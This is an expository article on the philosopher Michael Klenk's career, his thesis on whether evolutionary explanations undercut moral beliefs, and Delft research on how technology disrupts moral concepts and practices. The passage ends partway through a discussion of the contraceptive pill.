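# Michael Klenk: career and work, from moral epistemology to the ethics of technology

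## Studies, posts and public roles, 2011 to 2026

Michael Klenk is a philosopher and, since 2026, Professor of Practical Philosophy at the University of Technology Nuremberg. He spent the previous six years as an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, and many older web pages still list him there. He works in three fields. Moral epistemology studies whether people can know, or justifiably believe, that something is right or wrong. Metaethics studies what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true regardless of what people think. The ethics of technology studies how machines, software and infrastructure affect what people value and how they treat one another, and how engineers should design these technologies. Klenk began in the first two and took up the third after his doctorate. Since about 2023 he has worked mostly on the ethics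 of manipulation.

### From business to a doctorate in Utrecht

Klenk first studied business administration at the Cooperative State University of Baden-Württemberg in Stuttgart, graduating in 2011. The degree combined study with a job as a trader at Andretta, a fruit and vegetable wholesaler, which paid for it. During a semester at Bond University in Australia, he chose an introduction to political philosophy as his one free course. In *Academic Careers in the Humanities*, an interview with GSO, which advises researchers on their careers, he describes his turn to philosophy as almost an accident. He took a one-year master's degree in philosophy at University College London in 2012. Not yet ready to apply for doctoral posts, he then worked for two years as a management consultant at Atos Consulting in Munich. While there, he enrolled in a distance-learning psychology degree at the University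 of Hagen because he wanted to understand how empirical researchers study moral behaviour. He finished it in 2018.

In October 2014 he started a doctorate at Utrecht University as part of "Evolutionary Ethics? The (Meta-)Ethical Implications of Evolutionary Explanations of Morality", a research programme funded by the Dutch research council NWO. The programme was about what follows for ethics if natural selection helps to explain why humans make moral judgements at all. Klenk's training in both philosophy and psychology suited the project, but he had only one year of formal philosophy, and he credits his supervisor, Herman Philipse, with taking a risk that others might have declined. Hanno Sauer was the co-supervisor. The other team members were Julia Hermann, Jeroen Hopster, Wouter Kalf and Joeri Witteveen.

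According to the acknowledgements of Klenk's thesis, *Survival of Defeat* (2018), the group organised many conferences and its members criticised one another's drafts. Klenk also made research visits to Selim Berker at Harvard, Justin Clarke-Doane at Columbia and Guy Kahane at Oxford, all of whom had already published on whether scientific findings can discredit moral beliefs. For two years he chaired the PhD council of the Dutch Research School of Philosophy. He defended his thesis, on whether evolution takes away the justification of our moral beliefs, on 29 June 2018. He received a distinction, which he says is very rare in the Netherlands.

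Klenk went on publishing with the Utrecht group after he left. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists *Philosophy in the Age of Science?* (2020), a volume on philosophical method that he edited with Hermann, Hopster and Kalf. It also lists a paper with Hopster on what metaethics can learn from experimental psychology, and one with Sauer on whether people control their moral judgements well enough for moral progress to happen.

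### Delft: engineers, values and design

Klenk did not begin to think of research as a career until the last year or so of his doctorate. He decided to leave academia if he had no stable post by a set date. In 2018 he found a teaching job in Delft. A TU Delft profile from that period, *Dr. Michael Klenk*, says he tutored ethics for aerospace engineers, philosophy of science and a course on information technology and values, and managed a course on innovation and ethics for companies. His research plans were still mixed, and included a theory of how norms change, experiments on whether ordinary people take morality to be objective, and some work on social media.

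Almost immediately afterwards, Klenk took up a postdoctoral post in a project funded by an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. The project was "Design for changing values: a theory of value change in sociotechnical systems", led by Ibo van de Poel, a Delft professor of ethics and technology. Klenk's CV does not name it, but the publication list in *Design for changing values*, the project's entry in the EU's CORDIS research database, includes twenty papers and chapters that he wrote alone or with others. According to TU Delft's *2.5 million euro ERC grant for Ibo van de Poel*, the grant was to support three doctoral students and two postdocs over five years.

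Van de Poel started from a gap in existing design methods, which helped designers build values such as privacy or safety into a technology but assumed that those values would not change. Engineers laid out many energy and transport systems, for example, before sustainability was a central value, and rebuilding them takes a long time. The project therefore aimed to find a notion of value that allows for change, classify the ways values change, and develop design strategies that cope with such change, using energy systems and robots as its cases.

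Klenk's twenty items on the project's list date from 2019 to 2023, although the post lasted only from 2018 to 2019. They include a paper on evolutionary debunking, one on how artefacts can embody moral values, two on the COVID-19 pandemic and several on online manipulation, a wider range of topics than the project's title suggests. Klenk has said that he changed topics considerably between his doctorate and his postdoctoral work. The list suggests that the change was slower, and that he continued to work on the old subject for some years alongside the new ones.

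From 2019 to 2020 he held a Niels Stensen fellowship, a personal grant, at Stanford University and the University of St Gallen in Switzerland. He returned to Delft in 2020 as a tenure-track assistant professor in the Ethics and Philosophy of Technology section of the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. The section's professors include Van de Poel, Sabine Roeser and Jeroen van den Hoven. Much of its work starts from the premise that a technology is not neutral, because its moral effects depend on its design as well as its use.

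The Delft Design for Values Institute turns that premise into a working method across five of the university's faculties. Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, describe five phases. Designers identify the people and values a product will affect, define each value and translate it into concrete requirements, resolve conflicts between values, test a prototype, and monitor the product in use, because some effects appear only then. The method offers four ways to handle conflicts. Designers can tally the values on a common scale and look for the best total, set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all, find another adequate interpretation of a value that removes the conflict, or invent something new that avoids it. Klenk represented his faculty on the institute's management board, according to the announcement that the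 university had extended the institute to 2027 (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2022).

His largest role there was scientific lead of the 2024–2025 theme year on human autonomy. Udo Pesch, a colleague in the same section, had chosen the theme because he was concerned that systems which decide without human oversight might weaken people's capacity to decide for themselves. Klenk brought researchers together for workshops, courses and public events, and ran a workshop on how to measure manipulation. Philosophers have defined manipulation but have little data on it, and scientists who measure particular influences, such as misinformation, seldom use those definitions. The participants came from philosophy, psychology, computer science and law. One presented a simulated book recommender whose hidden influence pulled readers away from their initial preferences. Another proposed an experiment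 comparing what people say about privacy with what they choose, in either a neutral or a manipulative environment. The group also discussed a study of learned social behaviour in flies, and asked whether such models could predict manipulation or only detect its effects. The year closed with a conference on 18 June 2025. According to ECDA's *The Design for Human Autonomy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, known for his work on nudging, was to speak there.

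The second institute, the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, works on questions that companies and public bodies bring to it. Van den Hoven founded it for engineers and ethicists to work together. TU Delft reported at the launch that the centre's early partners were UWV, the Dutch agency for employee benefits, which wanted to handle personal data responsibly, and banks that hoped to detect suspicious transactions with AI without violating privacy or equal treatment. Klenk's exact position is not entirely clear, because his CV lists him on the management team, whereas TU Delft's *Our Team* lists him in the core research team, with AI and manipulation among his subjects.

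Klenk describes his first years on the tenure track as "shotgun mode", in which he pursued grants and papers on anything he found remotely interesting. He received tenure in 2023 and soon afterwards attended GSO's leadership academy, where he decided to concentrate on manipulation. He kept up some wider duties, including chairing the Van Hasselt Lecture, Delft's annual public lecture in practical philosophy, from 2023 to 2025.

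### Advising Rotterdam and Brussels

Klenk was a founding member of Rotterdam's Algorithm Advisory Board and served from 2022 to 2026. The city had promised to screen its algorithms for discrimination and wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Instellingsbesluit Algorithm Advisory Board* (2022), the municipal decision that created the board, tasked it with advising the city's executive, on request or on its own initiative, about the development, purchase and use of algorithms. Its advice is not binding, members serve four-year terms, and meetings are normally closed. The chair was Albert Meijer, a professor of public innovation at Utrecht. Marlies van Eck brought expertise in law, Maaike Harbers in AI and design, and Roel Dobbe in the safety of algorithmic systems.

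By the end of 2023 the board had held four regular sessions and produced four sets of advice with 42 recommendations, which Gemeente Rotterdam published in its *Jaarverslag Algoritmeadviesraad 2022-2023* (2024). In the first set, on the city's register of algorithms, the board wanted the register to start from a broad definition of "algorithm", because a simple calculation in a sensitive setting can do more damage than a complex one elsewhere. It also warned that a system can discriminate without using personal data, for instance when a postcode stands in for ethnic origin.

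The second set dealt with face-comparison software that city staff use when they register people who do not live in the Netherlands. The national government had supplied the software, and its use became public only through a freedom-of-information request. The board replied that Rotterdam has its own responsibility for any algorithm it runs, and that an independent supervisor should at least be able to check the source code and training data. Because staff who use such a tool every day tend to rely on it, the board also said that officials should reach their own judgement without seeing the software's result, and then compare the two.

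In April 2023 the city asked whether it might use sensitive personal data to check its welfare algorithms for bias. The board described this as a conflict between privacy and fairness that one meeting could not resolve, and admitted that it lacked the expertise to judge the city's idea of using synthetic data. But it insisted that some bias always remains, so politicians have to decide how much is acceptable. It also asked the city to examine two assumptions behind the project, that fraud was a serious danger and that AI would help against it. In the last set, on sensors in public space, the board pointed out that harmless data, such as readings from waste containers, can identify people when combined with other data.

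By then the city had declined only one of the 42 recommendations. In it, the board had urged the city to use value-based design to ask early in development how an algorithm could advance public values, instead of only checking for violations later. Rotterdam agreed that this mattered but answered that politicians, not civil servants, should choose the direction. The rejected proposal closely resembles the Delft method, but the board issued its advice jointly, so Klenk's own contribution cannot be separated out.

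In its self-evaluation of November 2023, the board acknowledged that its members had little time to prepare and shaped most of their advice on the spot. They also worried that outsiders would mistake them for a supervisory body. But in 2025 Gemeente Rotterdam named the board's advice as one of the reasons for revising its rules on AI, along with a report by the city's audit office and the EU's AI Act. Klenk's CV also mentions evaluations of government chatbots and generative AI. The advice from 2022 and 2023 was about neither, so that work presumably came later.

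In 2021 and 2022, Klenk was a contributing author in a project on guidelines for trustworthy public communication for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. According to the University of Technology Nuremberg's page *Prof. Dr. Michael Klenk*, he coordinated research, drafted reports and worked closely with Commission staff.

Since 2024 he has been an associate editor of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, whose editor in chief, Van den Hoven, founded the Delft Digital Ethics Centre. He also edits the "Manipulation" category of PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing.

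### Fellowships, Munich and the chair in Nuremberg

Klenk received several smaller distinctions during his time at Delft. He and Martin Sand, a Delft colleague and frequent co-author, won an essay prize from the Institute of Philosophy in Hannover in 2019. The Royal Dutch Academy of Arts and Sciences gave him an Early Career Partnership in 2022, and in 2023 he became a fellow of Das Junge ZiF, part of Bielefeld University's centre for interdisciplinary research. He visited the Università Vita-Salute San Raffaele in 2021 and Umeå University in Sweden in 2024 for research. His CV also lists a Best Paper Award for 2026, without the paper's title.

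Klenk received two larger awards in 2024: an ERC Starting Grant for CareNow, his project on manipulation, and a Carl Friedrich von Siemens Fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. The fellowship took him to LMU Munich for 2024 and 2025. There he joined the Chair of Practical Philosophy and Ethics and, according to LMU Munich, was also a senior visiting fellow in a junior research group on AI ethics.

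Conversations with professors in Munich also taught Klenk many of the unwritten rules of how German universities appoint people. He had started applying for full professorships soon after he became an assistant professor, at first without an offer, and he knew little about the German process. In one early procedure he asked the committee when the second round of interviews would be, an ordinary question in the Netherlands, but German procedures normally have no second round.

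The offer from Nuremberg came in 2025. The university is Bavaria's first new public university in almost thirty years, and it aims to combine technology with the liberal arts and social sciences. Klenk thinks his fit with that aim mattered more than anything else outside his research record, and that his years in business, which traditional philosophy departments do not always value, may have helped at a university that is still developing. His group there studies when it is permissible to influence other people and what duties we have to support their reasoning. Besides CareNow, the University of Technology Nuremberg's *Practical Philosophy* lists projects on designing for good influence, on the place of influence in the ethics of technology, and on grief and "deathbots", chatbots that imitate people who have died.

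## The doctoral thesis: whether evolution undercuts moral belief

Klenk's thesis, *Survival of Defeat*, takes its problem from a remark Charles Darwin made in 1871. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. This implies that natural selection influences what a species regards as right. Klenk adopts the leading modern hypothesis, which holds that early humans who cooperated well were more likely to survive, and that a capacity to grasp norms and feel bound by them made people better cooperators by discouraging them from taking a share of the hunt without offering one in return. Selection plausibly also influenced the content of some moral attitudes, such as the urge to care for one's children.

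This history raises a problem for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Klenk examines a version he calls moral objectivism, which adds that people have a good deal of moral knowledge. If selection favoured certain moral beliefs because they helped people cooperate, it would have favoured them whether or not they were true. Klenk's example is the honour code of some Mediterranean societies, under which a man who slept with another man's unmarried daughter had to marry her or be killed. The rule may well have kept order without being right. An evolutionary debunking argument applies this reasoning to morality as a whole, concluding that moral beliefs lose their justification because evolution, rather than moral truth, explains why we hold them. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce published the two best-known versions in 2006.

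An argument that a belief is unjustified because evolution shaped it needs a further premise, a general principle about when new information removes a belief's justification. Klenk thought debunkers often invoked such principles but rarely examined them. He spent most of the thesis looking for one that is both true and strong enough to support their conclusion.

### Red wedges and good reasons

Epistemologists call it undercutting defeat when a belief loses its justification because the believer learns that its grounds are unreliable, without learning that it is false. For example, a visitor to a factory sees wedges on a conveyor belt and believes they are red because they look red. Then the foreman tells her that a red lamp lights the belt. The wedges may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a good reason to think so. Evidence that they are not red would rebut her belief instead.

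Klenk asks whether evolutionary theory gives us reason to doubt our moral beliefs, even if it doesn't show that they are false. Michael Ruse makes the bolder claim that it does show this, which Klenk sets aside in the thesis because it depends on disputed metaphysics. He returned to Ruse in a 2020 paper with Jeroen Hopster. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Ruse's argument presupposes that people generally experience morality as objective, and recent experiments challenge that assumption.

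Klenk grants the realist that our moral beliefs start out justified. Without this assumption, there would be no justification to lose, and the challenge would be another case of general scepticism, like doubt about whether anyone can trust their senses. He also concentrates on fundamental beliefs, which do not rest on observation, because the rest of morality depends on them. One example is the belief that there is some reason to avoid causing harm.

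He then asks what determines whether a belief has lost its justification. Michael Bergmann and Alvin Plantinga hold that a person has a defeater, something that removes a belief's justification, if she firmly believes she has one, even unreasonably, or if a properly functioning person in her place would have one. Klenk objects that these two tests can conflict. In one example, Steve expects to pass his probation at work, but comes to believe for no reason that nobody can stand him for longer than two months. By the first test, his expectation has lost its justification, but a properly functioning Steve would dismiss the thought and still expect to pass. Klenk concludes that defeat requires a good reason, whatever the believer thinks of it, and he defended such objective conditions again in the journal *Ratio* in 2019. For the debate about evolution, this means that feeling uneasy about where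 our morals come from does not by itself remove the justification for our moral beliefs.

### Why Darwin drops out

As Klenk reconstructs her argument, Street supposes that moral realism is true and adds two historical claims, that causal forces influenced all our moral beliefs and that those forces have no systematic connection with moral truth. She concludes that we would then have reason to doubt all our moral beliefs. But many realists never thought that moral truths cause anything. They hold that people reach these truths in some other way, perhaps by rational intuition. Even a complete causal history of our beliefs would not rule this out.

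To block that escape, the debunker has to argue that nothing could explain why our beliefs match truths that have no effects. This problem is older than the evolutionary debate and comes from the philosophy of mathematics. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf asked how we could know anything about abstract objects such as numbers. Hartry Field later argued that if it is impossible in principle to explain why mathematicians' beliefs fit the mathematical facts, we have reason to distrust those beliefs. Moral realism faces the same problem whatever the history of our species. Street and Joyce had both conceded that upbringing or culture could replace evolution in their arguments. Klenk goes further and argues that the challenge does not need any causal account of our moral beliefs.

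Someone might object that the history of a belief can still add a reason to doubt it. If Alf swallows a drug that ruins his mathematical thinking, he has a reason to distrust his sums beyond any puzzle about numbers. Klenk replies that the example stipulates that none of Alf's mathematical beliefs remain reliable, and a debunker who stipulated the same about morality would be assuming the conclusion. Debunkers also can't easily show that evolution has led us into moral error, since they would need some moral beliefs to identify the errors. If their argument covers those beliefs too, it defeats itself, and if it exempts them, it no longer covers all of morality.

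Other philosophers give history a larger role. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, proposes a general schema in which whether a debunking argument is sound depends on the debunker's particular account of the belief's origin. Klenk's point concerns only an attack on all moral beliefs at once, so the origin of a single belief, such as the honour code, could still matter a great deal.

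### Third factors and a pill

Realists can try to meet Field's demand with a third-factor explanation. They look for something that explains both why we hold certain moral beliefs and why those beliefs are true, so that the two match although neither causes the other. David Enoch proposes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, so if survival is good, selection led them towards moral truths without responding to those truths. Erik Wielenberg argues that the cognitive faculties a creature needs in order to believe that it has rights are the same ones that give it rights, so creatures who hold the belief will tend to be correct.

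Critics reply that Enoch is using one moral belief to support the others. But it is hard to see how else anyone could defend a whole class of beliefs. A person who doubts her arithmetic can only check it by doing more arithmetic. If debunkers forbid this in ethics, they need to explain why they allow it elsewhere.

Andrew Moon suggested in 2016 how realists might avoid the circle. He imagined a pill that destroys the reasoning of 95% of the people who take it. Someone who has taken the pill should normally distrust her own thinking. But if a trustworthy scientist had told her beforehand that she was among the immune 5%, Moon argued, she would never acquire a reason for doubt, because she would already know she was immune. Moon left open whether a moral claim like Enoch's could do the same for realists.

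In *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, Klenk (2017) argues that they cannot do so with Moon's strategy. In the pill case, Anton is immune and remembers a scientist telling him so. Bert is not immune but has a vivid false memory of being told the same thing. Nothing in their own minds distinguishes them, so Moon's strategy works only if facts outside a person's mind can determine whether she has a defeater. Even if they can, in his view the moral case differs because the scientist had not taken the pill, whereas evolution has influenced every moral thinker. There was also no earlier time when our moral faculties were known to be sound. Realists would need a source of information independent of moral thinking to confirm that moral thinking works.

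Evolutionary theory can perhaps provide this for eyesight, since animals that see accurately avoid more dangers. But looking after one's children helps spread one's genes whether or not one ought to do it. Klenk therefore concludes that if all our moral beliefs lost their justification, we could not restore it. This conclusion does not refute Enoch, because Klenk assumes for the sake of argument that the loss has already happened. A realist whose moral beliefs are still justified may use them.

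### Would the bee people be our equals?

Some philosophers read the evolutionary challenge as a problem about disagreement. If our species had evolved differently, we would have rejected our present morals. On one influential view, a person should become less confident when an epistemic peer, someone equally well placed to judge, disagrees. Darwin's bee people may be such peers.

Klenk argues that people who had evolved differently would not be peers who disagree with us about morality. Those on evolutionary paths close to ours would still be cooperative primates and would mostly agree with us. Those on remote paths would disagree, but they would not be our peers. If a peer is someone with the same evidence, people who had evolved to live like bees would not qualify, because moral intuitions count as evidence and theirs would be different. A peer might instead be someone who is equally likely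 to be right. But if a creature disagrees with us about everything in morality, including what morality is for, we have no common ground for thinking its judgement is as good as ours. If it disagrees only about some things, it threatens only some of our beliefs.

The argument about total disagreement is the most vulnerable, since the bee people could dismiss us in the same way. Klenk can prefer our side only because he has granted that our moral beliefs start out justified. He also acknowledges that how similar the neighbouring evolutionary paths would be is an empirical question.

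Folke Tersman combined disagreement with the problem of reliability, arguing that if people disagree radically about whether survival is good, realists may not use the claim that it is good as a third factor. Klenk answers that the challenge assumes realists have some justified moral beliefs they can use, so an appeal to disagreement that undermined those beliefs would contradict that assumption. He also cites a study of 60 societies by Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, in which people everywhere approved of helping kin, coordinating for mutual benefit, fair exchange and settling conflicts. He calls this part of his case somewhat speculative.

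### Modal security

The remaining version concerns reliability and is Field's demand to explain the match between belief and truth. Justin Clarke-Doane has argued that a principle called modal security makes this demand harmless to realists. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) formulates the principle as the claim that evidence undercuts a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. A belief is sensitive if we would not have held it had it been false. It is safe if we could not easily have gone wrong about it, or about a sufficiently similar question, by the same method. Someone who uses a bad rule for working out tips may get 20% of $9.98 right, but her belief is unsafe because the rule would have given her wrong answers for other bills.

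The principle fits familiar cases well. If a pill makes people believe a claim or its opposite at random, anyone who takes it could easily have believed the opposite, so her belief is unsafe. Under the factory's red lamp, white wedges would have looked red too, so the visitor's belief that the wedges are red is insensitive. Clarke-Doane also asks what could be wrong with a belief if the new evidence suggests neither that it is false nor that its truth is insecure.

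Fundamental moral beliefs seem to pass both tests. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. Clarke-Doane and Baras infer that the most basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been false. Beliefs in these truths are therefore trivially sensitive, because there is no possible situation in which we hold them and they are false. They are also safe if we could not easily have believed otherwise, which is what evolutionary explanations suggest. Creatures like us were more or less bound to value survival, and the world of the hive bees is too remote to count. A good evolutionary explanation therefore makes these beliefs look more secure.

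Klenk accepts this reasoning about moral beliefs and concludes that the reliability version fails too. But he rejects the principle itself.

### The prince with the green book

Klenk adapts a story by Karl Schafer. A prince believes every mathematical statement in his green book, only because he loves green. His father, the king, has ordered the court mathematicians, who never make mistakes, to write only truths in it. If the prince came to prefer red, the king would have them write truths in the red book instead. The prince's beliefs are sensitive, because mathematical truths are necessary, and safe, because his method cannot give him a false belief. But he does not know any mathematics, because the king deserves all the credit for his being right.

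Klenk draws here on virtue epistemology, which treats knowledge as a success that comes from the knower's own ability. If the prince finds out about the arrangement, he learns both that his beliefs are bound to be true and that they are not knowledge. Moral beliefs may be in a similar position. They could not have been false, and we would have held them on any nearby evolutionary path, possibly because of something for which we deserve no credit. If learning this is a reason to give them up, modal security is false.

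Klenk gives the name "etiquette conception of defeat" to the view that we should give up a belief on learning that it is not knowledge, even if it may be justified and true. The name refers to table manners. A hungry person may regard them as a distraction, while another thinks a meal is worth having only if one eats it properly. Philosophers disagree similarly about whether belief aims at truth alone or at knowledge.

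The thesis concludes that evolutionary explanations undercut all the moral beliefs in question only if the etiquette conception is true. Klenk does not claim that evolution does undercut them, or that he has proved the etiquette conception. He reached his conclusion by eliminating rival accounts of defeat, and he says he may have missed some.

Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke, and separately David Faraci, defend one rival view, that a belief loses its justification when we learn that it has no explanatory connection with the fact it is about. If they are right, evolution might undercut moral beliefs without any appeal to etiquette. Klenk objects that, on such accounts, the realist's moral beliefs would never have been justified. Clarke-Doane and Baras contend that a natural argument for the explanatory view in fact supports modal security.

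### Why give up a belief that may be true?

Klenk has several answers, of uneven strength. Realists insist that we have moral knowledge, and the realist Russ Shafer-Landau wrote that realism without it has almost no appeal. This answer works only against realists. A more general argument relies on Timothy Williamson's view that one ought to believe only what one knows, which Klenk admits is controversial. He also describes a student who learns a famous philosopher's sound argument by heart and defends it without really understanding it, and he suggests that she ought to drop the conclusion. Finally, he argues that without the etiquette conception, nothing could undercut our most basic beliefs about necessary truths, which is strange if all our beliefs are fallible. He grants that this argument partly presupposes that something is wrong with realism.

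Clarke-Doane had already replied to this line of thought in 2017, arguing that a person who learns that her belief is not knowledge should stop believing that she knows, but may keep the belief itself. One of Klenk's own examples seems to support this. Sherlock Holmes may have good evidence that Moriarty is guilty without knowing it, and Klenk agrees that pointing this out should not destroy Holmes's justification. He says the cases differ because Holmes could still come to know, whereas we might learn that moral knowledge is impossible in principle. That distinction may save the argument against realists, but it fits badly with Williamson's rule, under which Holmes should also suspend judgement.

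Once the prince hears about the king's order, he has an excellent new reason to trust the green book. Klenk's definition allows for this because it concerns a belief together with the grounds for holding it. The prince can no longer rely on his love of green, but he could believe the same statements on the king's authority. A realist might say something similar after learning that her basic moral beliefs are bound to be true.

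In *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat* (2022), Klenk relies less on Williamson and more on his opponents' own premises. Defenders of modal security often argue that evidence undercuts a belief only by suggesting that it is not knowledge. Klenk argues that they should also accept the converse, that learning that a belief is not knowledge always defeats it. Otherwise they would have to approve of someone who thinks "p, but I do not know whether p", which he considers irrational. He calls his view the achievement conception of defeat. He also discusses epistemic achievement and debunking together in a book chapter, *Virtue Epistemology and Evolutionary Debunking of Morality* (2022).

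Klenk needs that converse to refute modal security, but Holmes looks like a counterexample to the converse. If safe and sensitive beliefs can fall short of knowledge, as the prince's do, modal security loses one of its supports but still fits the ordinary cases of pills and lamps.

Even with a complete defence of the etiquette conception, the debunker would still have to show that evolution deprives us of credit for our true moral beliefs. Klenk cites Ernest Sosa's account of an ability as a disposition in a person that makes success likely under normal conditions. Klenk leaves open whether evolved moral dispositions qualify. Eyesight also evolved, and that is no reason to deny people credit for what they see.

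## Research at Delft on how technology changes morals and concepts

After Utrecht, Klenk still asked what people can know about morality, but he increasingly asked how morals change and what technology has to do with it. *Omnivores and Synthesisers* (Klenk, 2020), a chapter about his own profession, explains what he thinks philosophers should do. It calls an academic discipline relevant to society if it purposely helps to solve that society's real problems, using methods its members expect to work. Real problems are those that keep a society from functioning well, such as the habit of dividing people into insiders and outsiders, irrational behaviour in systems designed for rational people, and global warming. To show that discovering truths is not enough, Klenk repeats a comparison by an editor of the *British Medical Journal*, who wrote that the original research on apoptosis, a form of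 cell death, was of high quality but had no measurable effect on health, while research on the cost-effectiveness of incontinence pads had little scientific standing but was useful at once.

Calling a discipline relevant is a value judgement, so the doubts about moral knowledge from Klenk's thesis apply here too. If there are truths about value that no experiment can establish, philosophers might discover what counts as relevant, but nobody has shown that professional philosophers are better at this than other thoughtful people. If experiments and observation can settle questions of value, other disciplines are better equipped to do it. If there are no truths about value, philosophy's relevance depends only on whether people want it, and Klenk sees few signs that they do.

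This is a harsh test, since a discipline can be useful without being uniquely good at anything, and Klenk concedes that only a strict view would demand a unique contribution. His advice is the same in all three cases. Philosophers should be "omnivores" who use empirical findings, including those about how reliable their own intuitions are. They should also be "synthesisers" who connect separate disciplines and bring the results to people who can use them. He names Herman Philipse, his doctoral supervisor, as a model. It is less clear why philosophers in particular should do this. Klenk suggests that they have time for it because they spend less of their training on statistics and laboratory methods, but he admits that this is a conjecture based on anecdotes.

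The chapter appeared in *Philosophy in the Age of Science?* (2020), which Klenk edited with Hermann, Hopster and Kalf. The volume also covers philosophical progress and method, and includes a chapter by Van de Poel on whether philosophers need new methods to become more relevant.

A 2021 paper by Klenk and Hanno Sauer connects moral knowledge with moral change more directly. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, moral progress depends partly on individuals freeing their moral judgements from biases and other distortions. Klenk and Sauer argue that most theories of progress assume people have more control over their judgements than they do. Klenk had asked in his thesis whether an influence on our moral beliefs takes away their justification, and with Sauer he examines whether people can do anything about such influences.

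### The ESDiT programme and Klenk's part in it

Much of the Delft work on moral change belongs to Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a Dutch research programme that began in January 2020 and runs until the end of 2029. A socially disruptive technology unsettles social practices, institutions or the concepts and values people use to judge them. The programme's founders had in mind technologies such as artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and climate engineering. According to TU Delft's *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, these technologies challenge ideas such as autonomy, responsibility and naturalness, so ethicists have to rethink those ideas before applying them. Three lines of research cover human beings, nature and society, and a fourth brings the results together.

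Philip Brey of the University of Twente has led the programme. Twente, Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht and Wageningen are the lead universities. The programme has seven participating institutions and a combined budget of 27 million euros, according to AcademicTransfer's job advertisement *Research Programme Manager for the multi-university, ten-year international research programme*. The money comes from the Gravitation scheme of the Dutch education ministry and the research council NWO.

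Klenk was formally a participant in the project, and TU Delft lists him along with about thirty colleagues, including Van de Poel, Hopster and Martin Sand. The management board also counts the chapter authors, Klenk among them, as members of the consortium in its foreword to the programme's introductory book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023). He is not listed among the board's current or former members. Neither source gives separate dates for his participation, so it is unclear when he joined or whether he left when he moved to Nuremberg.

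### When concepts stop fitting

The last chapter of that book deals with conceptual disruption, which occurs when existing concepts no longer fit what a technology has made possible. The mechanical ventilator is a standard example. From the mid-twentieth century, it could keep a patient's heart beating even when the patient showed no brain activity and was unresponsive. Such patients seemed dead in some respects and alive in others. A medical committee considered whether to redefine death and what each option would mean for organ transplants, and proposed the new concept of "brain death".

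Hopster, Brey and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, distinguish three ways in which concepts can fail. In a conceptual gap, people have no suitable concept. For example, some philosophers think intelligent robots deserve a degree of moral consideration, but robots don't fit well with either of the usual models for this, which are reflective humans, who can act morally, and sentient animals, who can be wronged. In a conceptual overlap, more than one concept seems to apply. People intuitively perceive social robots as alive in some sense while knowing they are not, so both "animate" and "inanimate" seem to fit.

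A conceptual misalignment is harder to notice because people go on using their concepts without difficulty, even though the concepts no longer express the values people would want them to express if they thought about it. For example, the public sphere in a democracy is supposed to be where a people debates its own affairs. Social media lets non-citizens take part equally with citizens in the debates that set a country's political agenda. People can still speak of "the public sphere" as before, although it is no longer tied to a self-governing people.

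The chapter recommends conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts for a purpose. If doctors could one day take a baby out of an artificial womb after forty weeks, "giving birth" would be an odd description, since birth involves two living beings and this event would involve only one. A new concept might help. In other cases, people may decide to keep the existing concept, such as that of a democratic public sphere, and argue about how to interpret it. Like technology, contact with other traditions can disrupt concepts. Western philosophers who encounter the African tradition of Ubuntu, which includes ancestors and future generations in the moral community, may have to rethink their concepts.

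Hopster and colleagues acknowledge that whether a case is a gap or an overlap depends partly on who describes it. In the ventilator case, one could say that doctors lacked a concept for these patients, or that they had two and could not choose. Sarkar (2025), reviewing the whole book, *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies*, finds the three categories useful for diagnosing problems but criticises the treatment of non-Western traditions as superficial. He also asks who has the authority to revise a concept. This is a serious difficulty for misalignment in particular, because recognising one requires knowing which values a community would endorse on reflection, which is again a question of moral knowledge.

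Klenk had a small part in the chapter, commenting on the text and modifying it with Björn Lundgren. Hopster led the team, and Guido Löhr wrote the first version of the section on the three types. The other authors were Brey, Samuela Marchiori and Kevin Scharp. Klenk's own metaethical interests are easier to see in *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics* (2024). According to the summary on PhilPeople, the paper is about how much moral disagreement still matters to realists if moral language evolved to help people cooperate and concepts are a kind of tool.

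### How technology can overturn a moral order

In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (2022), Hopster, Arora and colleagues examine how technology influences morals over decades and centuries. They define a technomoral revolution as a radical change in a society's morally significant practices in which technology plays a noteworthy role. They leave open whether the change is for the better and do not claim that technology ever causes it alone.

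Their first case is the end of duelling in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had argued that duelling stopped serving gentlemen's honour partly because businessmen and tradesmen took it up. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made this possible. Sword fighting took years of training that mostly aristocrats had, whereas almost anyone could fire a pistol. They use Klenk's idea that an object's affordances, the actions it makes likely, depend on the user as well as the object. The evidence for their suggestion is mixed. The historian Robert Shoemaker found that gentlemen still fought the vast majority of London duels between 1775 and 1800, although the share of other duellists had risen. He attributes duelling's decline to a gentler ideal of honour and to alternatives such as going to court.

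The contraceptive pill is a stronger case. About 30 million people worldwide used some form of contraception in the early 1960s, and about 900 million did by the mid-1990s. In the United States, the share of people who saw nothing wrong with premarital sex rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. Moral aims also influenced the technology, because the campaigner Margaret Sanger's organisation helped pay for the research that led to the pill.

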